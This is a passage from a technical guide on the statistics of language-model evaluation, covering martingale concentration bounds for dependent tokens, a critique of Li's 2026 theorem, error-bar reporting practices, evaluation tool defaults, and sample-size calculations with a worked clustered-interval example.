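There is also a quantity for which token dependence does not widen the interval. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on token i, and let mᵢ be the expected value of that loss given the earlier tokens. This is the average loss if the source of the text wrote the next token many times after the same context. The difference Dᵢ = ℓᵢ − mᵢ has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier tokens were.

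A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything so far. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can base each stake on earlier results, which makes the bets dependent, but the expected gain from the next bet is still zero.

For two tokens i < j, the tokens before j determine Dᵢ, and Dⱼ has mean zero given those tokens. The covariance E[DᵢDⱼ] is therefore zero, so the variance of the average of the Dᵢ is the sum of their variances divided by the square of the number of tokens, as it is for independent observations.

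Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to martingales. Suppose that, given the earlier tokens, the loss on token i must lie in a range of width Δᵢ. Then for N tokens,

P(|average of Dᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε² / Δ̂²)

where Δ̂² is the average of the Δᵢ². If every range has width 1, this is the same as Hoeffding's bound for independent scores.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used Azuma's inequality to limit how much a model's loss on its training text could understate its expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

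average of mᵢ ≤ average of ℓᵢ + Δ̂ × √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

Here P(h) is a weight assigned to model h before seeing the data, and it is larger for models that compress to a smaller file. The term ln(1/P(h)) accounts for having chosen the model using the same text, so an evaluator who tests a fixed model on fresh text can leave it out. The method caps the losses, which otherwise have no upper limit, by mixing a small uniform probability into the model's predictions.

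Earlier bounds treated each document as one observation, and they were informative only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which gave them a far larger N, 1.2 trillion in one dataset. Their bound for LLaMA2-7B, stored at 2 bits per parameter, was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was worse, at 6.39, because the larger file raised the bound more than the better predictions lowered it.

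### The same contexts or new documents

The gain in sample size comes with a change of estimand. If μ is the model's expected loss per token on new documents, the error of the average loss has two parts:

L̄ − μ = (average of Dᵢ) + (average of mᵢ − μ)

Azuma's inequality bounds only the first part, which comes from randomness in drawing each next token, given the contexts already in the text. The second part depends on whether those contexts are easier or harder than contexts in general. Lotfi and colleagues say their guarantee holds when next tokens are drawn again, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

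In the example of 100 documents, suppose that token losses always lie between 0 and 12 nats. Azuma's inequality then gives a margin of ±0.052 nats for the average loss, compared with ±0.062 for the interval for new documents. A guarantee that holds for any sample size is normally wider than an approximate interval for the same quantity, but this one is narrower because it leaves out differences between documents. If all 100,000 tokens came from one novel, the inequality would still give ±0.052, although we could not estimate from them how much the loss varies between novels.

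The naive interval of ±0.019 nats is far too narrow for the loss on new documents, but wide enough for the loss in these particular contexts.

Lotfi and colleagues defend their estimand by arguing that many next tokens are hard to predict even in a familiar context, so memorising the training text is not enough to achieve a good bound. They also estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across so few models.

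Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much the losses vary, whereas Azuma's inequality uses only their possible range. In their worked example, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token for a model with a training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. They bound the same quantity as Lotfi and colleagues, and acknowledge that the step from single tokens to full sequences is not fully understood.

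A guarantee for new documents requires that documents be independent, or some other assumption about how contexts arise. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averages first over the next token given its context, then over contexts, and finally over topics. Its bounds cover new texts on new topics because it assumes that the training topics, and the texts on each topic, are drawn independently.

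Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, also assume independent documents and predict only the last token of each. In their bound, the error from limited training data shrinks with the number of documents, not the total number of tokens. Longer documents help the model infer the context of the current document. Kong and colleagues say it is an open problem whether longer documents also speed up learning of the patterns that all documents share.

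Some questions are about a single text, so variation between documents plays no part and only the contexts in that text matter. For example, Radvand and colleagues test whether a particular model wrote a given text by comparing the average loss on the text with the value expected if that model had chosen each token. They write the difference as an average of martingale differences, which gives error guarantees for a text of finite length.

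## Deviation bounds for sequences of dependent tokens

Azuma's inequality bounds how far an average loss can deviate when the contexts in the text are held fixed. If the model generated the whole text again, the contexts would also change, because each token affects what is likely to follow. A bound that includes this variation requires a limit on how strongly one token can influence later ones. Mathematicians have proved such bounds since the 1990s, and a paper from May 2026 applies one to language models.

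### McDiarmid's inequality

Colin McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, covers any score f computed from N independent variables, not just an average. It requires a limit cᵢ on how much the score can change when variable i changes and the others stay the same. Then

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / ‖c‖²), where ‖c‖² = c₁² + … + c_N²

The list c = (c₁, …, c_N) is the sensitivity vector. Changing one score in an average of N scores between 0 and 1 moves the average by at most 1/N, so ‖c‖² = 1/N and the inequality becomes Hoeffding's. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% interval with a half-width of 1.358 × ‖c‖.

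The variance proxy here is ‖c‖², which equals 1 for a single score between 0 and 1. The proxy given earlier for Hoeffding's inequality was 1/4, but the two bounds are the same because the factor of 4 appears elsewhere in the formula here.

### Li's theorem

*Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences* (Li, 2026) replaces the assumption of independence with a measure of how much each token affects later ones. The measure uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. If a model writes "yes" with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, and "no" otherwise, the distance is 0.8.

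The influence matrix H has one entry for each pair of tokens. If token i comes before token j, H_ij is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of token j given two preceding texts that differ only in token i. This maximum covers all possible texts, including ones the model would almost never generate. All other entries are zero because a token cannot affect itself or an earlier token.

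H contains only direct influence, but a changed token can also alter later tokens that in turn alter others. The matrix Γ adds up all these routes:

Γ = (I − H)⁻¹ = I + H + H² + … + H^(N−1)

Suppose token 1 has an influence of 0.5 on token 2 and 0.1 on token 3, and token 2 has an influence of 0.4 on token 3. Then Γ₁₃ = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Li's theorem has the same form as McDiarmid's inequality, with Γc in place of c:

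P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / ‖Γc‖²)

If the score in the three-token example depends only on token 3, with c₃ = 1, then Γc = (0.3, 0.4, 1) and the variance proxy is 0.09 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.25. If the tokens are independent, H is zero, so Γ leaves c unchanged and the theorem reduces to McDiarmid's inequality.

### The proof

The proof measures how much the expected score can change each time the model writes a token.

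1. **Split the deviation into steps.** Let M_k be the expected score given the first k tokens. M₀ is the overall expectation and M_N is the actual score, so the deviation f − E[f] is the sum of the changes M_k − M_(k−1). These changes form a martingale difference sequence, because each has an expected value of zero given the earlier tokens. The range of the k-th change is at most the largest gap in expected score between two texts that agree up to token k − 1 and differ at token k.

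2. **Compare two continuations.** Take two such texts and continue both, choosing each pair of next tokens so that they agree as often as their distributions allow. The chance that they disagree is then exactly the total variation distance. If v_j is the chance that the texts differ at position j, then v_k = 1 and, for every later position, v_j ≤ H_kj v_k + … + H_(j−1)j v_(j−1). A difference at j can only come from differences before it.

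3. **Solve for the differences.** Substituting these inequalities into each other gives v_j ≤ Γ_kj. Each differing token changes the score by at most c_j, so the k-th change has a range of at most Σ_j Γ_kj c_j, which is the k-th entry of Γc. Hoeffding's lemma turns the range of each change into a limit on its exponential moments, and combining the limits over all N steps gives the theorem.

### A two-state chain

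For example, a model might write 1,000 tokens, each either A or B. The first token is equally likely to be A or B, and each later token differs from the one before it with probability 0.1. The score is the share of A's, and its expected value is 0.5.

The next token is A with probability 0.9 after an A and 0.1 after a B, so each token has an influence of 0.8 on the next. Earlier tokens have no further influence once the previous one is fixed, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The entries of Γ are therefore powers of 0.8, and each entry of Γc is at most

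(1/1,000) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.005

The variance proxy is at most 1,000 × 0.005² = 0.025, which gives a half-width of 1.358 × √0.025 = 0.215.

We can compare this with the actual variance. Two tokens k steps apart have a correlation of 0.8^k, so for a long chain the variance of the average is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 9

Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, calls the resulting variance per step the asymptotic variance. Here it is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the mean of the 1,000 tokens is about as precise as the mean of 111 independent ones.

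| Method | 95% half-width | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, assuming independence | 0.031 | 49% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, which is invalid here | 0.043 | 64% |
| Normal approximation with the asymptotic variance | 0.093 | 95% |
| Li's theorem | 0.215 | over 99.99% |

Because the tokens are dependent, Hoeffding's interval misses the true value more than a third of the time.

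### Why the guarantee costs so much

The interval from Li's theorem is 2.3 times as wide as the one from the asymptotic variance. A guarantee at any sample size usually widens the interval by a factor of about 1.4, which is how much wider Hoeffding's interval is than the normal one for independent scores (0.043 against 0.031).

The remaining factor of 1.67 arises because the theorem uses only the range of each step. Writing A instead of B changes the expected final share by up to 0.005. Hoeffding's lemma allows for the most variable case, in which both letters are equally likely and the variance is 0.25 times the squared range. In the actual chain, one letter has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the variance is 0.09 times the squared range. The square root of 0.25/0.09 is 1.67. The actual variances of the 1,000 steps add up to 0.00225, which matches the variance of the average.

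This factor grows with the strength of the dependence. For a two-state chain that is equally likely to switch from either state and has influence α, it is 1/√(1 − α²), which is 2.3 at α = 0.9 and 7.1 at α = 0.99. A strongly dependent chain rarely switches, but the theorem bounds every step as if a switch were as likely as not. For future work, Li proposes a bound that depends on the variance of each step.

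Tighter bounds exist for Markov chains. *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2018) multiplies Hoeffding's variance proxy by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. The two-state chain has λ = 0.8, so the factor is 9 instead of Li's 25 and the half-width is 0.129. *Optimal Hoeffding bounds for discrete reversible Markov chains* gives an exponential rate that cannot be improved for chains of this kind. It yields a half-width of 0.128, so there is almost no room for further improvement by this type of argument.

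### Scores read from the last token

Li's main claim concerns scores that depend only on the last token, such as the letter at the end of a multiple-choice answer. The sensitivity vector is then zero except for its last entry, c_N. If the total influence of all earlier tokens on any one token is at most α, with α below 1, Li shows that

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²(1 − α)² / c_N²)

The variance proxy, c_N²/(1 − α)², does not depend on text length. Li contrasts this with earlier bounds whose proxy grows in proportion to length, and presents the result as a mathematical justification for "the stability of long-context reasoning".

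The length of the text never mattered for such a score, however. A score that depends only on the last token always lies in an interval of width c_N. Hoeffding's inequality applied to that single score gives

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / c_N²)

This bound holds however strongly the tokens depend on each other, because it treats the whole answer as one random number. It requires neither α nor an influence matrix. Li's proxy is never smaller, since the last entry of Γc is c_N and the other entries only add to the total.

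Both bounds are useless for a single right-or-wrong answer, because the score lies between 0 and 1 and even the tighter bound has a half-width of 1.358. They become informative only when the evaluator averages many answers. With 500 independent answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.061, and Li's formula with α = 0.8 gives 0.304, five times as wide.

Some of that difference comes from a simplification in Li's formula. If each token influences only the next one, as in the two-state chain, an exact calculation of ‖Γc‖ gives 0.101. That is still wider than 0.061, and the evaluator would have to know H to calculate it.

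The bound limits how far a score can deviate from its expected value, whatever that value is, so a fixed variance proxy does not imply that a model reasons well over long contexts. A model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 10% as its contexts grew longer would satisfy the same bound at every length.

The paper's only figure plots two formulas for a hypothetical sequence in which each token depends on the previous five and α is 0.8, so it does not test the claim on a model. The proxy from the older formula rises with length, while Li's stays flat. At 1,000 tokens, the older formula gives 25,000c_N², while Li's exact proxy is about 1.5c_N² if the influence is spread evenly over the five tokens. The figure omits Hoeffding's proxy of c_N², which would be a flat line below both.

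### What earlier bounds already contained

Li argues that earlier work either separated the sensitivity vector from the dependence or could not handle text written in order. This is true of some of the earlier bounds the paper cites, but not all.

According to Kontorovich and Raginsky's *Concentration of Measure without Independence* (2016), Katalin Marton proved the first McDiarmid-type bound for contracting Markov chains. A chain is contracting if α, the largest total variation distance between the next-step distributions from any two states, is below 1. Li credits Marton with the factor 1/(1 − α)², which also appears in Li's theorem. Paul-Marie Samson later extended the approach to a different class of functions, with a factor of 1/(1 − √α)². For α = 0.8, Marton's factor is 25 and Samson's is about 90.

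*Concentration inequalities for random fields via coupling* (Chazottes, Collet and colleagues) uses the same basic proof as Li in 2007, splitting the deviation into steps and comparing two continuations of the same text. Its matrix D corresponds to Γ. The product of D and the sensitivity vector appears in the proof, but the final theorem replaces it with the looser product of their norms. For sequences, D conditions only on earlier symbols, although Li says the method requires conditioning on the whole structure at once, which would rule it out for text generated in order.

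The theorem in Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, has the weakness that Li describes. It uses only the largest entry of the sensitivity vector and multiplies its square by the number of variables, so the variance proxy for a last-token score grows with length. Their theorem for Markov chains covers every α below 1, with a factor of at most 1/(1 − α)², contrary to Li's claim that their approach fails when α is 0.5 or more.

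Paulin went further than Chazottes, Collet and colleagues and kept the product in the final theorem. The bound is

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / ‖Γ·C(c)‖²)

In this formula, Γ contains the probabilities that two coupled continuations differ, and C(c) sums the sensitivities within each block of variables. If each block is a single variable, C(c) is c. A theorem that Li's paper cites therefore already contained the matrix-vector product that Li presents as the remedy for length-dependent bounds.

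The closest predecessor, which Li does not cite, is *Optimal Gaussian concentration bounds for stochastic chains of unbounded memory* by Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi (2020). They study sequences in which each symbol can depend on the entire past, as tokens do in a language model. For each number of steps back, they take the largest effect that changing the symbol there can have on the next symbol, and they require the sum of these effects, α, to be below 1. When influence depends only on the distance between tokens, this is Li's condition. Their theorem has the variance proxy ‖c‖²/(1 − α)², which for a last-token score is exactly Li's bound.

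The table compares the bounds for the two-state chain with 1,000 tokens. The last column gives the variance proxy, as a multiple of c_N², for a score that depends only on the last token.

| Bound | Half-width for the average | Proxy for a last-token score |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality for the whole answer as one score | 1.36 (no information) | 1 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.129 | 9 |
| Li, exact product | 0.215 | 2.8 |
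| Paulin, exact product | 0.215 | 2.8 |
| Chazottes, Collet and colleagues | 0.215 | 25 |
| Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi | 0.215 | 25 |
| Kontorovich and Ramanan | 0.43 | 100,000 |
| Samson | 0.81 | about 360 |

The exact product helps when a score is much more sensitive to some tokens than to others, but it gives practically the same result as separate norms when every token counts equally. Li's own contribution is narrower than the paper suggests, but still useful. The theorem calculates Γ from direct influences, which can vary by position, and does not require a Markov chain.

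### Scores that add up over many tokens

Li's theorem can improve on Hoeffding's inequality for the whole answer when a score adds up small contributions from many tokens. Examples are the share of sentences in a long report that have a source, or the share of an agent's steps that follow a rule. Such a score can range from 0 to 1, so its range alone gives no useful interval for a single text. If total influence is at most α in both directions (on each token and from each token), the theorem gives a half-width of at most

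1.358 / ((1 − α)√N)

For 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.086 at α = 0.5, 0.215 at α = 0.8, 0.43 at α = 0.9 and 0.86 at α = 0.95. The last value barely narrows the range of a share, which already lies between 0 and 1.

Bounds for averages need a limit on how much each token influences the others, which Li's condition for last-token scores does not include. Suppose the first token decides the style of the whole answer and has an influence of 0.5 on each of the other 999 tokens, which don't affect each other. The total influence on any token is only 0.5, so Li's condition holds. But the first entry of Γc is about 0.5, so the half-width cannot fall below 0.68 however long the text is. The theorem is right to give a wide bound here, because an early choice in such a text can move the whole average.

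Li also applies the theorem to branching sequences, in which each variable depends only on its parent and has at most D children. The condition becomes αD < 1, and the factor for a sum is 1/(1 − αD)². With two children per variable, an influence of 0.4 therefore gives the same factor as an influence of 0.8 in an unbranched chain, and an influence of 0.5 or more violates the condition.

All these intervals describe variation across repeated answers to the same prompt, so they account for prediction noise but not the choice of items. Treating the prompt as the first part of the random sequence would not solve this, because changing the prompt can change the answer completely. When an evaluator has many independent answers, the ordinary standard error of their scores gives a simpler and narrower interval. Li's theorem is more relevant to a single long text or agent run, where the evaluator cannot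 estimate the variation between runs.

### Can total influence stay below 1?

The strength of a guarantee for one long text depends on α, which is probably not below 1 for real language models. Each entry of H is a maximum over all possible texts, so a single context in which one token determines another makes the corresponding entry nearly 1.

Such contexts are common. If a model writes "x = 17" and later repeats the value of x, changing the 7 to an 8 almost always changes the later digit. Whether the model opens a bracket or a quotation mark can determine which closing mark follows.

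*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) has an even simpler example, in which a small model is trained on a sequence of zeros and ones where each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is odd or even. Under this rule, changing any one of those three digits changes the next, so each has an influence of 1 and the total influence is 3.

Weak influences can also add up to more than 1. If every token in a 1,000-token text has an influence of 0.01 on every later token, the total influence on the last token is 9.99. Li's theorem still holds, because Γ exists for any H of this form, but its variance proxy for a last-token score is more than two million times c_N², the value Hoeffding's inequality would give.

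At temperature 0, changing an earlier token either leaves the next one the same or replaces it with certainty, so every entry of H is 0 or 1. The condition then fails if any token can affect a later one, even though the model gives the same answer every time and the score therefore does not vary. Li acknowledges that taking the maximum over all texts is stringent and suggests averaging over likely texts as future work.

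The limit cannot simply be raised above 1. Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi show that, however little the total exceeds 1, there are two-symbol sequences for which no bound of this kind holds for every length. These sequences have more than one possible long-run behaviour, and their averages depend on which one occurs. But the same paper also describes sequences that have such a bound even though their total influence is infinite.

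It also proves a bound under a different condition, that the product (1 − V₀)(1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)… is above zero. Here V_j is the most the next token's distribution can change when the last j tokens are fixed and all earlier tokens may vary. The half-width is McDiarmid's divided by this product. A model meets the condition if it has a limited context window and gives every token nonzero probability, but the product can still be extremely small. If V₀ to V₉ are all 0.9, the half-width is at least ten billion times McDiarmid's.

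### Attention windows and context windows

Li argues that the condition on total influence fits model designs that process long texts efficiently. One example is sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Li states that direct influence is then zero outside the window, so the total stays bounded however long the text is.

A bounded total can still be far above 1, and with a window of 1,000 tokens it could in principle reach 1,000. A token's influence also extends beyond one window, because the token affects the model's internal representations of nearby tokens in one layer, and the next layer passes that information further along. With 30 layers and the same window, information could travel nearly 30,000 tokens. Holding the intermediate tokens fixed, as the definition of H requires, does not block this route, because their internal representations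 still change.

Li's other examples are state space models and linear transformers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. If a token's influence on that summary fades exponentially, the total influence converges, but again not necessarily to less than 1. For example, an influence that starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10% with each step adds up to 5.

The evaluator could instead describe the model as a Markov chain and use one of the bounds for such chains. Zekri and colleagues show that this is always possible if the state of the chain is the entire context window. Each step then adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The influence of the starting text fades much faster at higher temperatures. In their small model, it became negligible after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but a million steps were not enough at temperature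 0.2.

The starting text affects a large model's state for at least as long as the context window, because part of that text stays in the window until then. This makes the available guarantees very weak. Paulin gives a version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains in which the variance proxy grows with the time this effect takes to fade. For a window of K tokens, the proxy is at least 4K times the one for independent tokens. The half-width for an average over N tokens is then at least 1.358 × √(4K/N), so it can be below 1 only when the text is more than seven times as long as the context window.

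## Reporting a score whose items are dependent

A published score of "72% ± 3" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator publishes a few more details with it. The 3 could be one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, and it may or may not account for clusters.

### What to publish

Miller suggests putting the standard error in parentheses after each score, as other sciences do, and listing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. The models and their scores in this example are fictional, but the benchmarks are real:

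| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | "Galleon" | "Dreadnought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 87.1 (0.8) | 83.1 (0.9) |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 91.5% (0.5%) | 82.9% (0.7%) |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% (1.6%) | 78.0% (1.5%) |

A second table gives the paired differences and the correlation between the two models' scores:

| Benchmark | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% interval | Correlation |
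|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5% (0.7%) | +1.2% to +3.8% | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | −3.1% (2.1%) | −7.2% to +1.0% | 0.64 |
| MGSM | −2.7% (1.7%) | −6.1% to +0.7% | 0.37 |

The conclusion from the MGSM row depends on clustering the standard errors. With the same correlation but naive standard errors, the interval would run from about −4.6 to −0.8 points, and Dreadnought would appear significantly better.

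These tables leave out some details that matter when items are dependent. Readers also need to know:

- what the clusters are, such as passages or repositories
- which larger set of items the interval refers to
- how many answers the model gave to each item, and how the evaluator combined them
- the level of the interval and the method, including the unit that a bootstrap resampled

Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) is a good example of stating the estimand. Its method is to run each input three or five times and resample inputs together with all their runs. The resulting interval is for the expected accuracy of a single model call. An interval for a system that takes a majority vote over several calls would require a different metric.

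Publishing every item's score with its cluster label also helps, because readers can then compute any interval they prefer. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies for the nine models in the MMLU reanalysis and so could not run a paired test. Chandrahas therefore calls the number of non-significant gaps, three, an upper bound, since pairing could only reduce it. That is true if the questions are independent, but accounting for clustering by subject could raise the number again.

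### Error bars in 2026

Laboratories now publish error bars more often, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts and tables and found that almost all the error bars showed one standard error on each side.

| Publisher | Error bar, as Arawjo describes it |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy ± standard error, for a multi-agent mathematics system |
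| Scale AI | Score ± an unlabelled number, called a "range" on the full leaderboard |
| Anthropic | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", with no level |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled in only two views of an interactive chart |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, labelled when the reader hovers over a point |

An error bar of plus or minus one standard error contains the true value about 68% of the time when items are independent. If the evaluator ignores the design effect of 2.71 from the earlier example of 100 passages, coverage falls to about 46%.

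Taken literally, Anthropic's label describes resampling the answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, which would measure prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, with five answers per problem, an error bar computed this way would be about half as wide as one for new problems. It would be the right bar for a claim about these problems only.

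Standard errors are still useful when the publisher labels them. According to Vellum, an AI software company, Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, well ahead of Opus 5 at 29.0%, Fable 5 at 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4%. If scores correlate at 0.5 between models, the standard error of a difference is also about 3.5 to 4.5 points, so none of the gaps among the other three models would be significant.

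Verbal comparisons of scores can also mislead readers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5 "(within error bars)". If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.9, a gap of one standard error of a single score is 2.2 standard errors of the difference, which is significant.

Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably drawn as bars that fade towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. This follows 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars than from bars with sharp ends.

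### Where the 16% figure comes from

Arawjo also repeats the widely quoted figure that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the source of this figure and covers papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Keywords and an automated screen reduced 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

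The 16.0% in the results is the share of papers that used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare scores. A paper with error bars but no test counts towards this figure, so the share that ran a test may be lower. A later passage shortens the description to "any statistical testing", and that wording is the one that spread.

The figure is based on about 71 papers from 2018 to 2024, mostly from the later years. It does not show how laboratories report new models in 2026 or how many of the 71 papers allowed for clusters. The coding was also somewhat subjective. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the true share of papers reporting uncertainty would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that most reported none.

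Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders report uncertainty for all main scores and justify the number of items. Their checklist does not mention clusters.

### What evaluation software computes by default

Most evaluators publish whatever error bar their software prints, and by default that is usually the naive one.

Inspect, the framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, typically reports accuracy and the naive standard error. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* lists these two numbers as the minimum for contributors to report. But according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, an evaluator can also obtain a clustered standard error by naming the field that holds the cluster label. The same option works for a t-interval with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, and for a Wilson interval with an effective sample size. These intervals are two of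 the better methods for a dozen or so clusters.

Its documentation illustrates clustering with GPQA's subject categories. Evaluators should be careful about copying this example, because GPQA's builders deliberately chose the three sciences it covers. Clustering by science would treat them as a sample of all sciences, and with three clusters the t multiplier is 4.30. The documentation also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, but the models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

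The LM Evaluation Harness is another widely used open-source tool. Its *Metrics* documentation gives the naive standard error for averages and a bootstrap for other metrics. The documented functions don't let users specify clusters. Perplexity per word is a partial exception. The harness stores one loss and one word count for each document, so resampling those pairs keeps each document's tokens together.

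Chandrahas's evalci, released in July 2026, reads results from the harness and computes intervals and paired tests. A separate function, `cluster_ci`, handles clustered items by taking the scores and their cluster labels and resampling whole clusters. An evaluator can pass it the differences between two models' scores to get a paired, clustered interval, which will be somewhat too narrow if there are few clusters.

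| Tool | Usual error bar | Several answers per item | Cluster label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Naive standard error | Averages them | Optional |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Naive standard error for averages | Keeps the first, unless the metric has another rule | Not in the documented functions |
| evalci | Wilson, exact or bootstrap interval, as the user chooses | Needs the cluster function | In a separate function |

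Inspect's averaging is a default that users can switch off, which brings back the pooling error described earlier unless they cluster by item.

### How many items a comparison needs

Evaluators can also use these formulas before running a test, to find out whether it is large enough. Let δ be the smallest true difference between two models that the evaluator wants to detect. In the notation used earlier, Miller's formula for the number of independent items is

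n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [Var(x_A − x_B) + P_A/K_A + P_B/K_B] / δ²

For a test at the 5% level, z_α/2 is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z_β is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85.

In Miller's example, the models have no prediction noise, the variance of the difference is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

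Miller makes a small error in deriving 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two scores with variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The correct variance is 1/12, which gives 727 items. The figure of 969 is correct for a correlation of one third.

The assumption of no prediction noise matters more, because models that write out their answers usually have some. With P = 1/6 for each model, the required number of items rises from 969 to about 3,900 if each model answers each item once, or to about 1,260 if each model answers each item ten times.

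Clustering further raises the number of items required. MGSM's clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so its design effect is about 3.5, and the requirement rises from 969 independent items to about 3,400 clustered ones, or 340 problems in ten languages. Translating MGSM's existing 250 problems into more languages would never be enough, because with ρ = 0.28 they cannot give more precision than about 890 independent items.

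However, a comparison needs the design effect for the differences between the models' scores, and 3.5 is the design effect for a single model's score. If ρ were 0.05 for the differences, ten items per cluster would give a design effect of 1.45, and about 1,400 items would be enough. An evaluator can estimate this ρ from earlier results or a pilot run. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters for a pilot, since randomly chosen items would include few pairs from the same cluster.

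The power calculator in evalci also has an input called ρ, but that ρ measures how much the same items are hard for both models being compared. Entering an intraclass correlation instead would give a meaningless result.

### From raw scores to a published line

Suppose a company wants a model to answer questions about its supply contracts. It draws 12 contracts at random from an archive of several thousand and writes 20 questions about each. Models A and B each answer every question five times, which gives each model 1,200 graded answers, 100 per contract.

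The company wants to know which model will do better on the rest of the archive, so the population is all the contracts in it. The contracts are the clusters, because the company drew whole contracts. The first step is to average the five answers to each question. Averaging the 20 questions on each contract then gives:

| Contract | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 77% | +14 |
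| 2 | 84% | 81% | +3 |
| 3 | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| 4 | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| 5 | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| 6 | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| 7 | 80% | 79% | +1 |
| 8 | 71% | 61% | +10 |
| 9 | 47% | 53% | −6 |
| 10 | 83% | 75% | +8 |
| 11 | 66% | 64% | +2 |
| 12 | 59% | 55% | +4 |
| Average | 72% | 68% | +4 |

A clustered t-interval is a reasonable choice with 12 clusters of equal size and scores far from 0% and 100%. For equal clusters, it needs only the numbers in the table. The 12 differences have a standard deviation of 6.74 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.74/√12 = 1.95 points. The t multiplier for 11 degrees of freedom is 2.20, so the 95% interval is 4.0 ± 4.3 points.

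The next table compares this with simpler calculations. The middle row assumes the question averages have a standard deviation of 36 points for model A and 27 for the difference.

| Calculation | Model A | A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers independent, models unpaired | 72% ± 2.5 | 4.0 ± 3.7 |
| Answers averaged, models paired, questions independent | 72% ± 4.6 | 4.0 ± 3.4 |
| Answers averaged, models paired, clustered by contract | 72% ± 9.0 | 4.0 ± 4.3 |

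Both simpler calculations would lead the company to announce that A is better. The clustered interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so A is probably better, but a tie is still possible. Clustering widens this interval much less than it widens the interval for A's own score, with design effects of 1.25 and 3.1 respectively.

The small number of clusters also matters here. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would run from 0.2 to 7.8 and just exclude zero. A result this close to the threshold is a good reason to publish the whole interval and not only a verdict. The company could write:

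> On 240 questions about 12 contracts drawn at random from our archive, model A scored 72.0% (95% CI 63.0 to 81.0) and model B scored 68.0% (60.3 to 75.7). The paired difference was 4.0 points (−0.3 to 8.3). Each score averages five answers per question. The intervals are t-intervals with standard errors clustered by contract, and they apply to similar questions about other contracts in the archive.

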